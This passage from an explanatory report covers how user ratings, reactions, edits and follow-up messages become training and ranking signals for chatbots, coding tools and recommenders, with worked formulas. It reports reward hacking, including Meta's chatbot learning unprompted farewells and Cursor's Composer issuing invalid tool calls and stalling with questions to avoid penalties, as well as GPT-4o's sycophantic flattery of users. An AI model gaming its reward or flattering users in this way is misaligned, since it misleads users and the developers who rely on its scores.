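# What users should be told when their ratings and behaviour train AI systems

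## What it means to supply a reward signal without knowing it

Companies that run chat assistants, coding tools and recommender systems record how people react to the output, and use some of those reactions to train the underlying models or decide what to show next. A reaction can be a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, or ordinary behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit, skipping a song or repeating a question with some irritation. Both are user feedback, meaning signals from people who use a product for their own purposes rather than people a company pays to rate its output. Some users know they are supplying this feedback, while others do not, or know only in the sense that they once accepted a privacy policy.

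### What a thumbs-up can become

Someone who asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, for help with an awkward email to a landlord might click the thumbs-up under a good draft. She probably means no more than "thanks".

A company may use a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to help decide whether to release a new version of a model. Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions and compare how those users behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings among the metrics for such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

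A rating can also bring the conversation into the training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, stores the whole conversation for up to five years. So her rating also submits what she wrote about the landlord, the unpaid rent and anything else she mentioned.

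A click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also become a reward signal, a number that rates an output and is used in training to make similar outputs more or less likely. OpenAI added data from these clicks to its reward signals in April 2025.

Reinforcement learning uses such numbers to train a model. As OpenAI describes it, developers give a language model a prompt, have it write responses, rate these according to the reward signals, and then adjust the model to produce more of what scored well and less of what scored badly. The rating combines several signals, each with its own weight, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

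Nobody can sit and score every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict the score that people would give. This is a reward model. The usual way to build one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the humans in it are mostly paid. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank these from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (four responses make six pairs, nine make 36). The reward model gives every response a score *r*, and the scores translate into odds:

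$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for *a* means raters should prefer it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit the raters' choices. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model, under a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. Without that penalty, it could drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

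A lone thumbs-up can't be used this way, because the user saw only one reply and had nothing to compare it with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround at Meta for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would get a particular reaction, using a label of 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not. A user who has never pressed the thumbs-up button can therefore still supply labels, all of them zeros.

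### Behaviour read as a verdict

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the user means it as a judgement. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company treats as a judgement although the user did not mean it as one. Nie and colleagues predicted, among other reactions, whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes of a reply. They tried five signals for selecting training examples and kept this one and the thumbs-up. Someone who stops chatting because their train has arrived gets the same label as someone who stops because the character was dull. The signal can still work because much of this error averages out over millions of conversations.

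Words typed in the course of a task fall somewhere between the two. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding assistants, describes a pipeline in which a language model reads developers' replies and labels each as approval or rejection of the previous step. "No, revert it" is easy to label as rejection. If the developer accepts the result and immediately adds a new requirement, the label is approval; if the developer restates the same requirement in other words, it is rejection. Developers who type "no, revert it" know they are judging the work, but they are doing so to get it fixed, and it may not occur to them that their reply will also be used as training data.

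Such labelling involves much interpretation. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model converts a user's reaction into a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or returns no score if the reaction is unclear. The model is told to treat sarcasm, silence, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the result as unclear, but to give "building on" the result an 80. It therefore has to judge whether a user's next request builds on the last answer or moves on from it.

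*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives a practical reason for harvesting feedback from conversations, which is that asking for it interrupts people. In the paper's experiments, using what users complained about, and not only whether they complained, improved a model on short questions that people had designed for testing, but not on longer and more complex ones.

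Recommender systems use the same data more directly. A typical recommender estimates how likely a user is to play, watch or buy each song, video or product it could show, and sorts the list accordingly. Skipping a song lowers the estimate for similar songs. Because these systems usually pool behaviour across people with similar histories, it can lower the estimate for strangers too. Behaviour used in this way is a ranking signal, and it can take effect within minutes, without a new language model being trained. However, the distinction between ranking signals and reward signals is becoming less clear. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports training a language-model shopping assistant on both users' behaviour and the complaints they made in conversation. Training on behaviour improved the assistant's recommendations, and training on complaints made it better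 at dealing with objections.

(The vocabulary is a mess, incidentally. The shopping paper uses the phrase "explicit behavioral feedback", while a Meta team that trained on heart reactions calls the hearts implicit, although a person who taps a heart plainly means to express something.)

### One's own service and everyone's

The woman with the landlord may think her thumbs-up teaches ChatGPT what *she* likes. Some products do personalise their responses this way. An assistant can store notes about a user and consult them later, which changes only her service and leaves the model unchanged. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes personalisation further by training on users' conversations together with their long-term history, and measures the gains user by user.

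Training a general model differs from personalisation. A user's click is combined with a very large number of others, and any resulting change affects everybody, probably months later and in a form the user could not trace back to that click. Companies do not always distinguish clearly between the two. OpenAI tells users in its help page on data use that sharing their content makes its models better at "solving your specific problems" and also improves the models' general capabilities and safety. Both claims can be true, but the first sounds like personalisation, while the page describes training.

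What a person would want to know depends on whether her feedback changes only her own assistant or a model that others also use. If she personalises her own assistant badly, she lives with the result, may well notice it, and can often undo it. She has no such check when her feedback changes a shared model, and the other people affected never chose her to represent them.

### Users and paid raters

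A paid rater in an RLHF project supplies roughly the same signal as a user who clicks thumbs-up, but under very different conditions. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and explained how to trade them off. For close calls, they told raters to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. During training the contractors had put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A company can change the standard its raters apply by editing their instructions, but it has no comparable control over what its users mean by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

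Raters also get paid, usually by the hour, as Nieman Lab reported of the rating platform Outlier. Occasionally they get credit too, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which thanks its contractors by name. Users seldom hear back. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 152 who had sent OpenAI written comments, 11.2% had received any follow-up.

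Even people who know they are raters can know little about the job. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays the account of Rachel Sawyer, a contractor rating AI output for Google, who was "shocked" at being told to work with distressing content.

A rater's judgement isn't simply better than the user's, because the rater has to guess what the user wanted from the email. Ouyang and colleagues concede this, and add that their method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Han, Chen and colleagues, the team behind Meta's heart-reaction work, make it their main argument for turning to users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, kept trained annotators as the main source of reward because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Instructed raters are also noisy, since Ouyang's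 training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Sometimes the reward signal for a user's conversation comes from someone else. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they believe the user wanted, and then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. The user's prompt and the contractor's ratings are both used in training, but only the ratings are a reward signal. The two are easy to confuse when people complain that a company "trains on my chats".

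### Three things a user may not know

An unwitting provider is a person whose behaviour serves as a training or ranking signal, but who doesn't know that it does or doesn't know what effect it has. This covers several kinds of ignorance, and a person can have some without the others.

Users may not know that anyone records their behaviour. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share what they had written, which suggests that they did not expect a human to read it. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that people give the company's chatbots their real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). This is weaker evidence, because people also give such details to services that they know keep records.

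A person may know that their ratings or behaviour are recorded without knowing that the records are used for training or ranking. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, someone asks how a thumbs up or down could help train a model. The reply is that it is not directly used for that and exists mainly to make customers feel heard. This is wrong, since Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's interface to train reward models for GPT-4. Their survey also shows that many people do know about this use. Among those who wrote comments, the main motive was to contribute to AI development. But Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts, within months of ChatGPT's launch, so their figures are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions who came later.

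A person may know that her behaviour trains a model without knowing what change it pushes for, or for whom. If she likes an email because it is short, the reward model may still learn to favour its warmth. A user who keeps chatting with one of Meta's characters pushes, very slightly, towards characters that keep people chatting, and Nie and colleagues state that engagement was their goal. No one can fully know what their behaviour will teach a model. OpenAI's thumbs signal probably helped to make GPT-4o more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to flatter and agree, and even OpenAI did not foresee this. But a company can usually disclose which behaviour counts, what goal it counts towards, and whether the result reaches one user or all of them.

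Evidence about one kind of ignorance does not carry over to the others. A survey on privacy mostly measures whether people know they are being recorded. A notice can tell people that their data will be used for training without telling them how it will change the model. For example, the users whose prompts Ouyang and colleagues trained on saw a pop-up each time they switched to one of the models concerned, saying that their prompts could train future versions. An experiment that tells participants which task their choices will teach an AI gives them much more information than an ordinary privacy notice does, so it is an unreliable guide to what people do after reading one.

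What must companies tell the people whose ratings and behaviour they use, and does telling them make their feedback more accurate, more strategic or scarcer? If she knew that her ratings train a shared model, the woman with the landlord might check whether the legal advice in the email was right before approving it. She might instead rate strategically to change what the system does later, for example by giving a good draft a thumbs-down because she wants fewer exclamation marks. Or she might think about the rent arrears in that conversation and stop giving ratings. If informed users gave worse signals, companies would have a reason to keep quiet, but they might still be obliged to tell users.

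## How a reaction or an edit changes a model

In 2025 a team at Meta trained the company's chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart reactions that users leave on its replies. Han and colleagues published enough detail for readers to trace the steps from a user's tap to the changed model. At several of these steps the engineers had to decide what a heart meant, and their decisions shaped what the chatbot learned.

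### Choosing a signal

The team wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to whether people kept using the product. According to the paper, the choice of reaction "often begins with 'vibes'" and is checked later.

The team tested whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted whether they were active in the second week, using a logistic regression that adjusted for how much each person had used the chatbot on that first day. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 1.08 times as high. The odds ratio was 1.05 for a thumbs-up and 0.93 for a thumbs-down. If half of a group would otherwise have stayed, a ratio of 1.08 means that about 52% would.

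This is fairly weak evidence for choosing hearts. Users give them to about 0.1% of messages, so a ten-point difference is a hundred times the average rate. A difference that large probably comes from people who sent a few messages and gave a heart to one. People who already like a chatbot are also more likely to give hearts and to come back. The regression can't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users, and the team's later live test counted hearts but didn't measure whether users came back.

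### Training a classifier on hearts and silence

The team then assembled a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label *y* of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They took a small Llama model, replaced the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a single probability *p*, and trained it to predict the label. This is the reward model, which they call P[Love]. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

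$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Suppose the classifier predicts a 2% chance that a reply will get a heart. If the reply doesn't get one, the loss is 0.02, and training barely changes the classifier. If it does, the loss is 3.9, nearly 200 times as large, and training raises the score for that kind of reply.

Because each heart belongs to a different conversation, the classifier could learn which *conversations* attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. Han and colleagues tested this on a public set of paired comparisons. They removed one reply from each pair, labelled the remaining reply 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a model on the result. It picked the better of two replies only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that losing the comparisons does little harm, but the raters had judged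 every pair, so the test leaves out the effect of users choosing when to react.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Only one message in a thousand received a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. The team therefore upsampled the messages with hearts, raising their share of the training data to 10%, or 100,000 of the million examples.

Upsampling inflates the scores. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they are 1 to 9. The inflation is the ratio of the two:

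$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} = 111$$

To turn a score *s* back into a real probability, one divides its odds by 111:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{s}{s + 111\,(1-s)}$$

When the classifier gives a reply a score of 0.5, the true chance of a heart is about 0.9%. A score of 0.9 means about 7.5%, so even a reply with a very high score will probably get no heart. The inflated scores do little harm when the classifier only ranks replies, because correcting them never changes which of two replies scores higher. But they would mislead anyone who read them as the share of users who were pleased.

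The same arithmetic shows how little of the traffic the classifier learns from. If the 100,000 hearts were all on separate messages, the team needed roughly 100 million messages to find them. Each reply in the training set without a heart then represents about 111 like it.

### Who is heard

A zero in this data covers someone who hated the reply, someone who found it useful and got on with their day, and someone who never discovered that pressing and holding a message brings up a heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates two things that such a label combines, namely whether the user liked the reply and whether the user bothered to react. Roughly:

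$$P(\text{reaction}) = P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{reacts, given liking it})$$

Suppose people asking about tax like 80% of the replies they get and give a heart to one in a thousand of the replies they like, while people chatting for company like 40% and give a heart to one in a hundred of those. Tax replies would then get hearts 0.08% of the time, and companionable replies 0.4%. A classifier trained only on hearts would score the companionable replies five times as high, even though people liked them half as often.

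Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts appeared mostly in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often at the end, where they served as a goodbye. Correct factual answers sometimes got hearts too, but P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. P[Love] also gave low scores to proper refusals, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

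Clicks have a similar skew. *InitGen* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests ways to begin before the user has asked for anything and learns from which suggestions people click. In one of its live trials, frequent clickers saw about 23% of the suggestions but supplied 43% of the clicks. Adjusting the training for how active each user was improved the results, which suggests that less active users wanted something different. This kind of adjustment can't recover what people who never click want.

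### From a score to a changed chatbot

P[Love] can score replies, but it doesn't write any. To change the chatbot, the team gave it prompts, had it write four replies to each, kept the one that scored best and trained the model towards it, over about 10,000 steps. Hearts were one of three goals. Paid annotators' judgements supplied the reward models for helpfulness and safety, and each reward model had its own set of prompts. In symbols, training looks for the chatbot π that maximises approximately

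$$0.7\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{safe}}] + w\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{love}}] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Each 𝔼 is an average score over the relevant prompts, and the last term penalizes differences from the starting model π₀. The team trained three versions that differed only in *w*, the weight on hearts, which was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one.

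They then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% rise is small in absolute terms. On a base of 0.1%, it comes to 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The moderate version gained about 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. The interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send dozens and some users give far more hearts than others. The true margin is therefore probably wider, and the moderate version's gain could plausibly be zero, though the aggressive version's gain is much more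 certain.

The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report declines of 4% and 16% in reward scores, but these scores have no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. Converting the scores into odds is more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which means a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, a modest but real loss. The moderate version scored 0.07 points below the baseline, so a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time.

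The chatbot also became bubblier and began to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the chatbot learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user types gibberish several times and gets a cheerful goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking. Training on hearts that users gave to pleasant conversations taught the chatbot to end conversations, which no user had asked for.

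Before any of this training, P[Love] had seemed very reliable because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the team had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. A proxy can predict well for models that were not trained to score highly on it and still be misleading for one that was.

Nie and colleagues, the Meta team working on AI characters, later decided against using such signals as direct rewards. They noticed that users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so a classifier trained on thumbs scores long answers above clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can score well by recognising the type of conversation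 and ignoring the quality of the reply.

A failed release made the team more cautious. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version better than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In live use, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% among people who chatted with the characters. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. It kept using user reactions, but in a smaller role. The system writes several candidate replies to a real user's prompt, predicted user reactions help to rank them, and the next model learns to imitate the highest-ranked replies.

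A conversation can influence a model even when nobody reacts to it. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce a model's use of emojis by removing them from all of the reward model's input, so that emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the prompts were real conversations with emojis in the earlier turns and the model copied that style.

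### Suggestions accepted and edits kept

Coding tools have more signals to learn from, since a developer has to do something with each suggestion. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has a feature called Tab that predicts a developer's next change. The developer presses the Tab key to accept the prediction or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

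They illustrate the training with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth showing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model learns to stay quiet. (The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion.) Whoever sets these two numbers decides how much interruption a developer should put up with, and the developers' keystrokes do the rest.

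A method called policy gradient turns the rewards into changes in the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the model's suggestion, *R* is the reward and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The ∇ term on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make that suggestion more likely. A positive reward moves them in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way, in proportion to the size of the reward.

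The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model being trained. After each update the old reactions are out of date, so Cursor has to give developers the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took one and a half to two hours per round. Developers were therefore supplying the data and testing each new version at the same time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This means developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

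In March 2026 Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the same approach for Composer, a larger model that carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours. The software records how developers respond, converts billions of tokens of interaction into reward signals and adjusts the model's weights. The new version must pass automatic tests before it goes out to users. A developer who discards an edit in the morning may be working with a model trained partly on that rejection by the evening.

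In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give neither the underlying rates nor margins of error, so it is hard to say how much a developer would notice. An edit may also stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has read it closely yet.

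Composer learned two ways to hack its reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be in the right format. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these never earned a negative reward, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward came from the edits it made and it could not lose points for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

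Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions and Cursor's learned to ask more, though users didn't have to change their minds about questions in either case. Each model learned to avoid what lowered its score. Users tended to give Meta's chatbot hearts at the end of a conversation, and a question keeps the conversation going. Cursor's model was penalised only after an edit, which it could put off by asking a question.

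Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such cheating harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done won't put up with it, whereas a simulated test just records a higher score. This is plausible for failures that users can see. But the engineers caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and an individual developer would have seen only an assistant that asked a lot of questions. The argument also holds only if, as they say themselves, the reward "truly captures what users want".

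*SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, in The Next Web, reports that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which does this kind of training, took effect on 14 August 2026. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. On its *Composer* product page, Cursor still presents training on real user interactions as part of how it improves the model. It also announces a much larger model, built from scratch with SpaceX's AI division using the two companies' "combined data and training techniques".

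### Reading a verdict out of the next message

Cursor's count of dissatisfied follow-ups depends on software that can detect when a message expresses dissatisfaction. The crudest method is to look for particular words. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for personalising an assistant. The scheme subtracts a point if the user's next message contains "redo" or "incorrect", and adds up to one point if it contains "thanks" or "continue". The score counts for less if the message has little to do with the previous topic, since the user may have moved on.

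*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users' follow-up messages expressed a view of the previous reply. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. Most users who expressed a view were complaining. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

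The team sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the neutral ones in the middle. That left about 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4. Their reward model does not predict the score in one go. It estimates the chance that the true score is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these up:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

A reply with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. The advantage of this method is that it allows unequal steps, so the gap between a rejection and a correction can differ from the gap between mild interest and delight.

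The resulting reward models did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests and worse on others, but they did better on a hard test of whether a reward model can judge accuracy regardless of style. The same amount of data gave better results when it came from ten times as many people. This fits the evidence on frequent clickers and gives companies a technical reason to gather feedback from many people.

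Users sometimes get angry when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the examples. When tested, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal only 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% of the time with them. However, the corrections also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer, from 97% to 72%. A few hundred annoyed users, or a few hundred decisions to overrule them, can thus change which requests a model answers and which it refuses.

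Estimates of how much feedback such conversations contain vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, while Peng and colleagues found it in fewer than one follow-up in five. The samples differ greatly in size, but most of the gap probably comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request, or asking for something the reply left out, as negative feedback. They would therefore count "could you label the y-axis?" as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues might treat it as just the user's next question.

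Automatic labelling can be unreliable too. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every message in these conversations as positive, negative or neither. Its labels matched the human ones 55% of the time. (Peng and colleagues used a newer model and found it accurate when they checked 200 of its labels by hand.) Even correctly labelled praise was a poor sign of a good response, because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

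Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of users' complaints helped only with short questions, even though complaints point to a failure. On a harder benchmark, one small model scored 56 after training on GPT-4o-mini's new replies to randomly chosen requests. It scored 52 when the requests had led to complaints, and 32 when the new replies also addressed the user's complaint. One explanation they offer is that the benchmark's instructions were already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

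*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that needs no labels. After a user replies, the method shows the reply to the same model and measures how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier answer if it had already seen the reply. Training then makes the model more likely to use the words that fit better given the reply, and less likely to use those that fit worse. If the user asks for a more direct answer, for example, the padding becomes less likely and the substance more likely. The user's request for a better answer has in effect edited the earlier one.

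### When actions replace words

Polite users are a problem for all these methods. Someone who gives up on an assistant may type "thanks anyway", which a keyword counter would record as a success. *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. It also suggests learning from actions, since "actions carry no courtesy". A shopper who gives up politely has still bought nothing, and a returned parcel can reveal a mistake that wasn't apparent at the time.

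Training on users' actions also leaves some people out. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* used purchases as the reward and kept only the sessions that ended in one. This makes the signal clean, but people who browsed and left without buying had no influence on this stage of training, and some of them may have left because the assistant was bad.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router, a component that decided whether a quick model or a slower "reasoning" model should answer each question. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and whether the answers were correct. A user who got a quick answer and then chose the slower model was helping to train the router on questions of that kind. A switch from the slower model to the quick one is harder to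 interpret, because the user may have disliked the answer or just been tired of waiting.

The router changed which models people received. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users getting reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Four months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for Go, the cheapest subscription, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note of 11 December 2025, which announced the end of "automatic model switching for reasoning".

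OpenAI said feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder also cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. It adds that those models cost more to run. The two explanations are compatible, since people who leave during a long wait are giving a kind of feedback. But they were reacting to the wait, and many probably didn't know that a different model was answering their question. The withdrawal also removed a safety feature, because the router had been sending messages to better-suited models when they showed signs of distress. OpenAI said the new default model scored better on safety tests.

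## How user approval can mislead training

Meta's engineers caught their chatbot's unwanted farewells in a trial, but OpenAI released its model to all ChatGPT users before noticing a more serious side effect of rewarding user approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had made five major updates to it in about a year, each combining many small training changes that engineers had first tested separately. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

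Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, but it did not blame the whole episode on that data. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

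The update did well in most of the checks before launch. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though its published rules for its models already covered the subject. Fortune pointed out that, under those rules, the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI gave the good results more weight than its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

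The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

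OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, published on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, treat bad behaviour as grounds to block a launch even when A/B results were good, run early trials with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI did not promise in either explanation to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

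The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, and noted that it had collected them for a couple of years. But Cooper and Zafiroglu had already reported that feedback from ChatGPT's interface helped train GPT-4's reward models, so what was new in April was probably a separate reward with its own weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a Reddit comment from OpenAI admitting that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

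In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on GPT-4o's training in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). According to passages that ziyunli excerpts online, the model owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. These comparisons record only which reply the user liked more, and early versions trained heavily on them showed no appreciable improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked the results.

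OpenAI remained interested in user signals after the rollback. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals", according to the Journal, as quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this to mean chasing engagement even if that increases sycophancy, but "better use" could also mean correcting for sycophancy.

### Approval comes before the consequences

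Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT whether she can withhold rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. It tells her she is entirely within her rights, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. Her rating records that she liked the answer when she read it. If a court disagrees with the answer three months later, nobody will ask her to rate it again, and her original rating may already have helped to train a model.

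A paid rater wouldn't see the court's decision either. But the woman is also judging a reply about her own conduct, and she has good reason to like being told she is right. Her landlord might see the advice differently but can't rate it.

None of this requires users to prefer flattery by a wide margin. Training searches for whatever raises the score, so it can turn a slight lean in the ratings into a consistent habit. An invented example shows how it can also turn several harmless changes into a harmful one. Say a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on the thumbs reward, and the two rewards have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The flattering reply's overall advantage is

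$$0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 3 = -0.5$$

so training still favours frankness. Now suppose that memory lets the model aim its flattery better, so that the gain on the thumbs reward rises from 3 points to 5:

$$0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 5 = +0.1$$

With both changes, training favours flattery. Adding memory without the reward based on thumbs ratings would have made no difference, because no part of the score would have rewarded better-aimed flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen a frank model both times. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it used, but the example fits its account of changes that looked fine individually but caused trouble together.

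### Training on simulated users

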